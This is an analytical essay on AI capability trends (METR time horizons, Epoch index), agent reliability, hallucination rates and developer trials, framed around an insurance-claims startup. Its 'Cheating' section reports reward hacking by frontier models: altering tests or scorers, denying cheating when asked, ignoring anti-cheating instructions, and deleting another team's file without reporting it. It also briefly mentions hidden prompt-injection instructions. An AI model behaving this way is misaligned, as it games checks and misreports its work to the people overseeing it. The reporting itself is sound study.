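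### Doubling times from 2025 to 2026

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) introduced the method after finding that the time a task takes human experts strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. For models released since 2019, the horizon had doubled about every seven months. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. The paper also noted that the horizon might have doubled faster in 2024, every three to five months, but a later forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, points out that only six models supported this.

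In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the task set. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 that were flawed, and changed 53 others. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The new estimates depend heavily on the year from which one starts counting:

| Published | Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time for three doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
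| March 2025 | 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3 times | 21 months |
| January 2026 | 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 months |
| January 2026 | 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 13 months |
| January 2026 | 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 9 months |

The last column shows how long the claims company would have to wait for the model if its work followed METR's trend. The company has money for twelve months. At the rate since 2019, it would close long before the model arrived, and at the rate since 2024, the model would arrive with three months to spare. The rate since 2023 is too uncertain to show whether the model would arrive in time. The confidence interval for its doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, so three doublings could take from under 11 months to almost 16.

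Part of the speed-up came from the new tasks rather than new models. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old task set and 131 days on the new one, with mostly the same models. On the new set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ a little in difficulty from the old ones and says the trend is "somewhat sensitive to task composition".

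The horizons of individual models are much less certain than the doubling time. METR's estimates on the revised set include these:

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
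| Claude Opus 4.6 (first estimate) | 14.5 hours | 6 to 98 hours |

The figures for Opus 4.6 come from Aigazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new AI task time horizon record*, which reported METR's announcement in February 2026. METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting on 3 March, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, an essay by a forecaster, puts the model's time horizon at about 12 hours. The interval first reported spans a factor of 16, or four doublings. At 131 days per doubling, that is about 17 months of progress, so the Opus 4.6 result alone could not show whether the frontier was a year ahead of the trend or some months behind it.

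The interval is wide because METR had too few tasks that were hard enough for the newest models. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and the newest models failed few of them. METR needs enough failed tasks to find where a model's success rate falls to half, so the estimates depended on a handful of long tasks. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it also warned that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". It had no horizons for several other recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

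### The November 2026 update

On 20 November METR published a new set of much longer tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays from The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. That rate is about tenfold growth in a year, and it falls between METR's January figures for models since 2023 and since 2024. It therefore gives no sign that progress slowed during 2026, and no clear sign that it sped up again.

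Faisal gives no confidence interval for the work-week estimate. The interval is probably wide, because most of the human times in the new set are estimates. Paying several professionals to spend a week or more on each task is expensive, so METR has less evidence about the difficulty of these long tasks, where it needs the most.

The update also includes tasks that no program can score. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, models designed AI evaluations for METR's researchers to use, and staff judged the results. None of the designs was useful to METR, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. The same article describes Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas models of a year earlier were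 "clearly below the bar". This does not fit perfectly with the finding that no design was useful, but perhaps the best designs met a minimum standard without being ones that METR would run.

METR concludes in the title of its post that the capabilities are improving rapidly and "are getting harder to measure". Matt Putz, one of the researchers, told MIT Technology Review that tasks involving judgment are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and he expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish. There were few such tasks, and a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" can't be used to calculate a doubling time. A company can reasonably infer that models got better at this kind of work within a year, but it cannot work out from METR's figures when the models will be good enough.

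The insurance agent's job mixes the two kinds of work. A program can check a quotation against the text of a policy, so quoting accurately resembles the tasks on which METR finds fast growth. Deciding whether a claimant's account of a burst pipe is plausible takes judgment, and competent claims handlers may disagree.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's chart covers one family of tasks, while the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (Epoch AI) combines many benchmarks into a single scale. It uses item-response theory, a statistical method similar to those used for school examinations, to estimate each model's ability and each test's difficulty together from the pattern of which models pass which tests. This makes models' scores comparable even when the models took partly different tests.

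Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Its newsletter of 11 November reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, a five-point gain takes about four months. Within a week, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched the record.

Points on the scale don't correspond to any unit outside it. A manager can roughly interpret a time horizon of five hours, but nobody can say what a model with 174 points can do that a model with 169 cannot. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried both leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's own office, and neither met the standard for an employee.

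A steady gain of 14 points a year and a horizon that grows tenfold can describe the same progress. In METR's equation, the logarithm of the horizon is proportional to the model's ability, so equal yearly gains in ability multiply the horizon by equal factors. Nguyen and Fithian calculated an ability score for each model from METR's data and rescaled it, and the results were almost identical to METR's own horizons. The index therefore supports METR's trend with a wider range of tests, but it doesn't show that we should expect exponential gains in any other quantity.

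The index also provides evidence that progress has sped up at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved on the index about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing research on AI. If that is right, the pace could increase further without new ideas from people. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check the scores but not the explanation. METR also says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

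### Objections to METR's chart

Critics have most often questioned whether the human completion times are accurate. In the task set revised in January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and the times for the other 26 were estimates. The trend for the most capable models may therefore depend on those estimates.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) treated each human completion time as uncertain and carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. If the people METR hired were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. METR also averages only the successful human attempts, and counting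 the failures raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

A constant error in the human times does not change the doubling time. If every human time is double its true value, every horizon is doubled too, and the time between doublings stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change it. Suppose the experts estimate short tasks correctly but give double the true time for tasks of more than a day. If the frontier really grew fivefold in a year, crossing from short tasks to long ones, it would appear to have grown tenfold, and a doubling time of 5.2 months would look like 3.6. ErnestScribbler identifies a related bias that could also change the doubling time, which is that stronger professionals worked on the harder tasks. Testing for it requires data that METR has not released. The November set relies on estimates even more, so this objection has become stronger since January.

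A second objection is that METR's tasks are close to what AI companies train on. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and adjusts towards whatever earned a good score. This works best when a program can do the scoring, as it can for code, mathematics and all of METR's original tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose results are harder to verify.

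METR largely agrees. It says its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, that agents did worse on messier tasks in its original study, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of a program checking it. In other domains it found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Its judgment tasks are an attempt to measure what the old set missed. So METR defends the growth rate but not a reading of the horizon as a general level of skill. (OpenAI reported in the week of the update that its models do worse on tasks from its own staff than on METR's original ones, and Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is growing.)

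For some kinds of work, the method fails. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study in which the time a task took humans hardly predicted whether models succeeded at understanding videos, and work by Mertens and colleagues with a similar result for a broad range of job tasks. When longer tasks are not reliably harder, a company can't say that the model it needs is three doublings away. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles and obtained clear horizons, but warns that they depend on the family of tasks and on the people used for comparison.

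Nguyen and Fithian's own objection is to the shape of the curve. METR's equation assumes that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, so that going from 3 to 30 minutes is as big a step as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data and found it almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take a person 25 minutes were hardly more difficult for models than tasks that take 3, so the first tenfold step was much easier than the second. Outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, the relationship was close to the one METR assumes. Their version also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's method did.

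The correction has the largest effect on models of the GPT-4 era, whose horizons lie between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of the corrected horizons fall outside METR's confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same. METR had tried a more flexible curve in March 2026 and found no improvement. Nguyen and Fithian think this is because METR fitted a separate curve to each model, when all the models could share one.

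They say they do not challenge the exponential growth. Their criticism weakens inferences from the early part of the chart, such as a claim that going from four minutes to fifteen minutes was as big a leap as going from four hours to fifteen hours. It also raises a problem for the future, because nothing guarantees that difficulty will keep rising evenly for tasks of a week or a month. If difficulty flattened again, the horizon would shoot up while models improved only slightly, and if it rose steeply, the horizon would stall while models kept improving.

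Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as the Celsius scale does, where each degree is the same amount of extra heat. Progress across the same models can therefore look exponential on one scale and steady on another, as it does on METR's and Epoch AI's. This is right, and it is a problem for anyone who wants to say how much "smarter" models are getting. It matters less to a builder, who needs to know only when the success rate on a particular job will pass a particular level. That rate can be measured in plain percentages, although neither chart shows when it will pass that level.

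### Exponential growth or a curve that flattens

The pace assumption also holds only if the trend continues. Many things that grow exponentially at first, such as epidemics, follow a logistic curve over time and level off below a ceiling. METR says it does not fit such a curve because it has seen no evidence of growth slowing, and because the early part of a logistic curve looks so much like an exponential that small differences in the data would give very different ceilings.

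If we cannot tell from the early part of a curve where its ceiling is, we also cannot tell from it that there is no ceiling. When an exponential path reaches a horizon of E, a logistic curve with the same beginning and a ceiling of K is at about E / (1 + E/K). With a ceiling of 160 hours, about a month of work, the logistic curve is at 32 hours when the exponential reaches 40. METR's intervals are too wide to distinguish the two.

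After one doubling time, the exponential path reaches 80 hours and the other reaches 53. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, they reach 400 and 114 hours after a year. Two founders who agree on every measurement to date could make forecasts for next year that differ by a factor of 3.5, and METR's data would not show who was right. Nguyen and Fithian cite a February 2026 analysis by Jonas Moss that also concludes that METR's data cannot distinguish between trajectories.

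The data also cannot rule out faster growth. When METR combined its old estimates for the earliest models with revised estimates for the rest, a single exponential fitted slightly less well than before. The doubling time is also shorter for models since 2024 than for models since 2019. A faster exponential may have begun around 2024, or the growth rate may be rising.

The arguments for a slowdown rest on what drives progress, not on the shape of the chart. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster pace partly to companies moving a growing share of their computing power to reinforcement learning. That share can't grow for ever, and the author expected the pace to fall again in 2026 or 2027. The November figure of 3.6 months shows no clear fall by late 2026. METR's finding about AI speeding up research at Anthropic is a reason to expect faster progress, and nobody has measured how the two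 effects will balance.

The data can support a short-term forecast. Growth has continued through almost eight years of new models, two revisions of the task set and a change in training methods, so it would be surprising if it stopped in the next few months. Weil, Sengottuvelu and Cherny plan for two to six months ahead, which is about two doublings at the fastest of METR's rates and less than one at the slowest. If growth began to flatten towards a ceiling of 160 hours, a founder who needed one more doubling from 40 hours would get it some months late, while a founder who needed three doublings, to 320 hours, would never get them.

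## Measurements of the flaws: reliability, false statements and cheating

Longer time horizons help a project only if the flaw that holds it back also shrinks, which is the assumption of relevance. An average success rate can't test this assumption, because it shows what share of tasks an agent completes, but not whether the agent would complete them again, whether it can tell which ones it got wrong, or how much damage its failures do. Measurements of these properties show that some flaws have shrunk as models improved, others depend mainly on how a developer trains its models, and a few have barely changed.

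### Small errors over long tasks

Even a low error rate per step can make a long task likely to fail. Suppose the insurance agent needs 100 steps to process a claim, gets each step right 99 percent of the time and can't recover from a mistake. Its chance of finishing without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. At 99.9 percent per step, the chance is 90 percent. To get 98 percent of claims right, the agent could make only about one mistake per 5,000 steps.

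The same calculation explains why better models can take on longer tasks. An agent that errs on 0.5 percent of steps has a 37 percent chance of completing 200 steps without an error, the same chance that an agent that errs on 1 percent has of completing 100. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon means the error rate per step has halved.

The assumptions are too pessimistic for many tasks. An agent that writes a program can run it, see that it fails and repair it. If such checks catch nine errors in ten, the agent with 99 percent success per step finishes 90 percent of its tasks instead of 37. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated runs on a task usually end the same way, whereas random slips would spoil some runs and not others. The formula works best for jobs in which nobody notices a mistake until the end. If the agent copies the wrong date of loss from a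 claim file, every later step may rely on it.

### A study of agent reliability

The most detailed evidence on reliability comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The Princeton team tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The team took its idea of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where regulators ask how a system fails as well as how often.

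They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require a general assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent works in airline customer service, where it talks to customers and can issue refunds or change bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

The agents attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The team then reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20 percent, and changed the names and formats of the data. They asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing, and had a language model judge whether the agent had broken rules, such as the rule to verify a customer's identity. They calculated twelve metrics in four groups from the results.

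| Group | Metric | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Same success or failure on repeated runs | Low in all models |
| Consistency | Types of action | Same mix of actions on each run | Much higher than for order |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Same sequence on each run | Lower than for types |
| Consistency | Resources | Similar cost and computing use on each run | Varies a lot, especially on GAIA |
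| Robustness | Faults | Success when tools fail | Near the maximum for most models |
| Robustness | Environment | Success when data formats change | Near the maximum for most models |
| Robustness | Prompt | Success when instructions are reworded | Varies widely, modest gains in the latest models |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence matches the success rate | Clearly better in recent models |
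| Predictability | Discrimination | Higher confidence in successes than in failures | Better on τ-bench, flat or worse on GAIA |
| Predictability | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together | Used for the overall score |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule | Clearly better in recent models |
| Safety | Harm severity | How serious the broken rules are | Mostly low to moderate |

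Outcome consistency is the easiest metric to misread. If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², and the team averages this over all tasks. The score is 1 at p = 1, 0.64 at p = 0.9 and 0 at p = 0.5. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because its outcome never varies.

Imagine two agents that both succeed 60 percent of the time. Agent A always solves the same 60 percent of the tasks and scores 1. Agent B solves every task on 60 percent of its attempts and scores 0.04. A claims company could give agent A the kinds of claim it handles and keep the others for its staff, but it could not do that with agent B, because any claim might go wrong. (With only five runs per task, an agent that succeeds at random half the time would score about 0.2 on average, so the method is a little generous to inconsistent agents.)

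Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability, the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, and it was similar across the three developers' models. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99 times and causes a catastrophe once. On τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in every model.

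They suggest that models may find it easier to behave the same way each time in customer service because it follows a more fixed structure than GAIA's open-ended tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. They suspect that calibration and safety improved because developers trained for them, though the companies' training methods are secret. Consistency and discrimination may be harder to train, or developers may not have tried yet.

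Part of the flat trend could come from the metrics. When a model goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0, although any user would prefer the newer model. If this were the main cause, agents should be least consistent on tasks of medium difficulty. On GAIA they were not, and consistency usually rose or fell steadily with difficulty. A bigger problem is that two of the three robustness metrics were already near their maximum, so they could hardly raise the overall score. The team acknowledges that it tested only some of the environment changes that agents meet in practice.

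Models also look more consistent on METR's tasks. The 83 percent of cases in which Nguyen and Fithian saw identical outcomes would give a score of at least 0.83 on the Princeton formula. METR's tasks range from a minute to many hours, so most are probably far too easy or far too hard for any one model, which then passes or fails them every time. A company is more likely to see inconsistency on tasks at the edge of what its model can do, which are the tasks targeted by the advice to build early.

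The study covers two benchmarks and stops in mid-2026, before Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. For a builder, the most important limitation is the use of only one scaffold per benchmark, because another scaffold might have made the same models more reliable. The team set the models' adjustable randomness to zero wherever it could, so the same agents may be less consistent in ordinary use.

### The argument that capability brings reliability

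METR, by contrast, expects horizons at high success rates to grow like its 50 and 80 percent horizons. On the curve METR fits, with a slope of 1, a model whose 50 percent horizon is one hour fails on half of the tasks that take a person an hour. With a horizon of ten hours it fails on 9 percent of them, and with a horizon of a hundred hours on 1 percent. At the tenfold yearly growth of METR's November update, the horizon would grow from one hour to a hundred in two years.

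Rabanser and colleagues argue that one of two equally accurate agents may be much easier to deploy safely than the other. In response to the objection that a capable enough model will also be reliable, they accept that a perfectly accurate model would be perfectly consistent and right to be certain of every answer. But current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and people keep giving better models harder work.

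These findings are compatible because they come from different kinds of measurement. METR counts every failure on fixed tasks, and that number is falling. The Princeton metrics try to remove the effect of accuracy and measure how predictable the remaining failures are. An insurer is better off with an agent that misjudges 1% of claims instead of 10%, but it still has to check the agent's work unless it can predict which claims the agent will misjudge.

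Suppose the agent judges 90 of 100 claims correctly, and the company sends the 50 claims with the lowest confidence to its staff. If discrimination is perfect, all ten mistakes are among those 50, and the company can settle the rest automatically. If the agent's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, about five mistakes remain among the automatic settlements, the same as if staff had reviewed 50 claims at random. Discrimination is one of the abilities that did not improve on GAIA.

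METR's evidence also can't rule out a floor under the error rate. Suppose an agent fails on 2 percent of tasks for reasons unrelated to their length, such as an ambiguous instruction. Its 50 and 80 percent horizons would hardly change and would keep rising together, but the agent would never reach 98 percent reliability on any reasonably long task. METR would probably miss such a floor, because it derives both horizons from one fitted curve and gives each task one fixed wording. Its trend is therefore good evidence that waiting will help a project that can tolerate one failure in five, but much weaker evidence for a project that needs 98 percent reliability.

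### False statements

A customer asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounts for people travelling to a funeral. It replied that he could apply for a refund after the trip, which was false. The airline refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay damages. Rabanser and colleagues cite the case as a failure of predictability, because nothing in the reply suggested that it might be wrong.

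Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, has a test for this flaw. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its 6,000 questions, which come from academic and industry sources and cover 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and business. A model may answer or decline. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, so it measures how often a model makes something up when it doesn't know.

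If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 10 wrongly and declines 30, its hallucination rate is 25 percent, or 10 of the 40 questions it did not answer correctly. This rate is easy to confuse with the share of its answers that were false, which is 14 percent (10 out of 70).

The rates of leading models in late 2026 differ widely. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon at 4 percent. In November the firm measured 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at the maximum setting for effort, which is how much a model reasons before it answers. This setting can change the result. Carbon's 4 percent is for medium effort, and in October the firm measured 11 percent for it at high effort.

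The firm has run the test on several generations of models, which makes it possible to follow the flaw over time:

| Newest OpenAI flagship | Highest accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% (GPT-5.5) | 17% (Grok 4.20) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 1% (MiniCPM5-1B) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2) | 4% (Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon) |

Models have steadily become much more accurate. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly. In October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the change can't have caused the rise to 79 percent.

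The hallucination rate follows no such trend. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest rate in the table, at 1 percent. It almost never guesses when it lacks the answer, so a model doesn't need to be powerful to avoid inventing things.

Claude Fable 5.2 shows how the two measures can diverge. Artificial Analysis also reports a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and ignores refusals. Fable 5.2 got 79 percent correct and a net score of 67, so it answered about 12 percent of the questions wrongly. That is 12 of the 21 percent it did not get right, a hallucination rate of about 57 percent. Earlier figures from Artificial Analysis give its predecessor 24 wrong answers out of 33, or 73 percent. The new version makes half as many false statements, and more of that reduction comes from answering more questions correctly than from refusing a larger share of the rest.

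Developers also publish their own hallucination rates. Fortune (2026) used the Internet Archive to track changes to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra. The announcement first gave rates of 12.2 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.2 percent for Astra. By late afternoon the figures were 9.4 and 2 percent, and OpenAI changed them again later. Both pairs of figures show a large improvement on OpenAI's own test, but the reported improvement grew from almost threefold to almost fivefold in a few hours. A builder would be unwise to plan around such a figure without testing the model on the project's own questions.

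### Why models keep guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why models make false statements. A model learns general patterns from its training text, but some facts follow no pattern. If a person's birthday appears only once in the text, or never, the model has no good way to work it out. It could say that it doesn't know, but most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Developers compete on these benchmarks, so they have a reason to produce models that guess. Artificial Analysis makes the same argument about developers' incentives.

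Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the instructions. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses x points and declining earns nothing, a model with a chance p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p)x from answering. Answering is therefore better than declining only if p is above x / (1 + x). With no penalty, the model should always guess. The threshold is 50 percent for a penalty of 1 and 90 percent for a penalty of 9.

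The net score of AA-Omniscience subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so a model can earn the top score while guessing fairly often. A hypothetical cautious model might answer only half of the questions correctly but have a hallucination rate of 4 percent. It would give 2 wrong answers in 100 and have a net score of 48, well below Fable 5.2's 67. If each wrong answer lost nine points, the cautious model would score 32 and Fable 5.2 would score minus 29. An insurer that loses more from one invented clause than it earns from nine correct quotations should prefer the cautious model, which most benchmarks would rank far lower.

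This explanation matters for the forecast behind the build-now argument and for the repeated predictions that hallucination would soon end. More capable models would stop guessing if guessing came only from ignorance. But if developers' incentives also encourage it, it may last through several more generations and then fall sharply in one, when a developer decides to train against it. The gap between Google's models and OpenAI's suggests that this has already happened at Google.

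### Cheating

A capable agent can also fail by reward hacking, which means finding a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task as intended. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that modified the tests or the scoring program, often successfully. Reinforcement learning encourages this whenever a shortcut earns the same score as doing the task properly.

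The problem has persisted. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of AI, reports that agents sometimes ignore explicit instructions not to cheat while referring to those instructions in their reasoning.

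NIST, the US standards agency, warns that cheating may become a larger problem if more capable models are better at finding new ways to cheat. If that is right, a builder who waits for a better model could get an agent whose failures are harder to spot. The claims company would much prefer an agent that leaves a file unfinished to one that marks the file as checked without reading the policy.

The newest measurements don't show cheating rising with capability. In December 2026 the security firm Gray Swan published results for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting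 it.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

General progress can't explain differences this large. Google's Gemini 4 Neon came out one day after GPT-6.2 Astra and cheated in 8.0 percent of runs, ten times as often as Astra. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. Developers' training choices must matter a good deal, although these models also differ in capability and nobody has separated the two effects. Cheating rates can also fall quickly within one company, as they did between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

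The small differences mean less than the large ones. Faisal gives an interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5, so the test can't show reliably that it cheats less than Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself. A test can count only the cheating its designers recognise, which is a weakness if better models cheat more subtly.

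Other tests put the developers in a different order. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and found cheating rates from 0 to 13.9 percent. These rates depend heavily on which shortcuts the designers include. Gray Swan also tested indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting it, although they cheated more than OpenAI's. A claims agent reads documents that strangers send in, so the company may care more about resistance to prompt injection than about cheating.

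### Which flaws are worth waiting for

The claims company can expect later models to know more and to fail less often on a file of a given length, because both trends have lasted through several generations. It has less reason to wait for a model that guesses or cheats less, because some models already on sale do so less often than others. If its agent invents policy clauses, it should try another developer's model before waiting for the next release. The same probably applies to calibration and obedience to rules, if Rabanser and colleagues are right that these improved because developers trained for them.

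Two years of fast progress hardly changed how consistently agents behave, how much their costs vary between runs, or how well they can tell which of their answers on open-ended work are wrong. The evidence therefore gives least support to waiting for improvement in these areas, and a project that needs it now has to supply it through its scaffold or its staff. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable if it works alone.

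An error rate of one misquoted policy in fifty doesn't show which kind of flaw the agent has, but the company can find out by running a few hundred settled claims through the agent five times each. If the agent gets the same quotation wrong every time, it probably misreads that kind of policy, and a more capable model may well read it correctly. If the quotation is wrong in only one run of the five, the company shouldn't count on the next model to fix it, but a program that compares each quotation with the text of the policy will catch it now. If the mistakes cluster in files where the policy is missing, the agent is guessing, and the company should compare models on how often they decline to answer.

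## Trials and logs of real work

A batch of settled claims is still a test, because the company already knows the right answers. On a live claim nobody does, so someone has to check the agent's decision, and checking takes time. Suppose a task takes a person h hours by hand and the agent succeeds with probability p. Writing the instructions and checking the result takes c hours. If a failed attempt leaves nothing useful, the person then does the task by hand, and the average time is

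c + (1 − p) × h

The agent saves time only if p, the share of claims it gets right, is greater than c/h, where c is the time needed to check its work and h is the time needed to do the claim by hand. Suppose it gets half of all eight-hour claims right and a person redoes the rest. If the check takes three hours, the average falls from eight hours to seven. If the claims handler has to reread most of the file and the check takes five hours, the average rises to nine. Benchmarks measure only p, so someone has to watch people work to learn c.

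### METR's trials with experienced developers

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Most used a code editor with Anthropic's Claude models built in. The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent).

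Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. It had actually increased their time by 19 percent. This is a good reason to discount any builder's own account of how much time a model saves, including accounts from people who advise others to start early.

The result surprised METR because the best models at that time could complete, without help, 40 to 52 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems that users had reported in open-source programs (METR, 2026). The formula above shows how the trial result and the benchmark scores can both be true. These developers knew their projects very well, so h was small, and explaining a task to a model and correcting its code could easily take more time than the model saved. The trial therefore gives little evidence about beginners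 or unfamiliar code, and none about today's models.

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with a similar design, involving 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new recruits took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, so the raw results do not establish that AI helped. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that recent models probably do speed developers up materially, and that the true effect was likely larger than the raw estimates.

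Its reason is that the developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Others joined but held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, since METR might have told them to do those without AI. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25 percent. If the developer holds back three of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will measure a saving of only 14 percent. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up.

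The second trial had a timing problem too. Many developers now run several agents at once, each on a different task. If someone starts three agents and collects three finished tasks an hour later, each task is recorded as taking an hour, though the developer averaged 20 minutes per task. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, an OpenAI study of its coding agent Codex by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that more than 10 percent of users manage at least three agents at once at some point each week. METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable, so it is changing the design and looking at alternatives, such as automated analysis of coding agents' logs.

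Only ten developers came back, and they may have been the ones who minded working without AI least. Even so, a change from 19 percent slower to 18 percent faster within about a year is large. A founder who had concluded from the first trial that coding tools do not work would have been wrong by the second.

### Code that passes the tests but fails review

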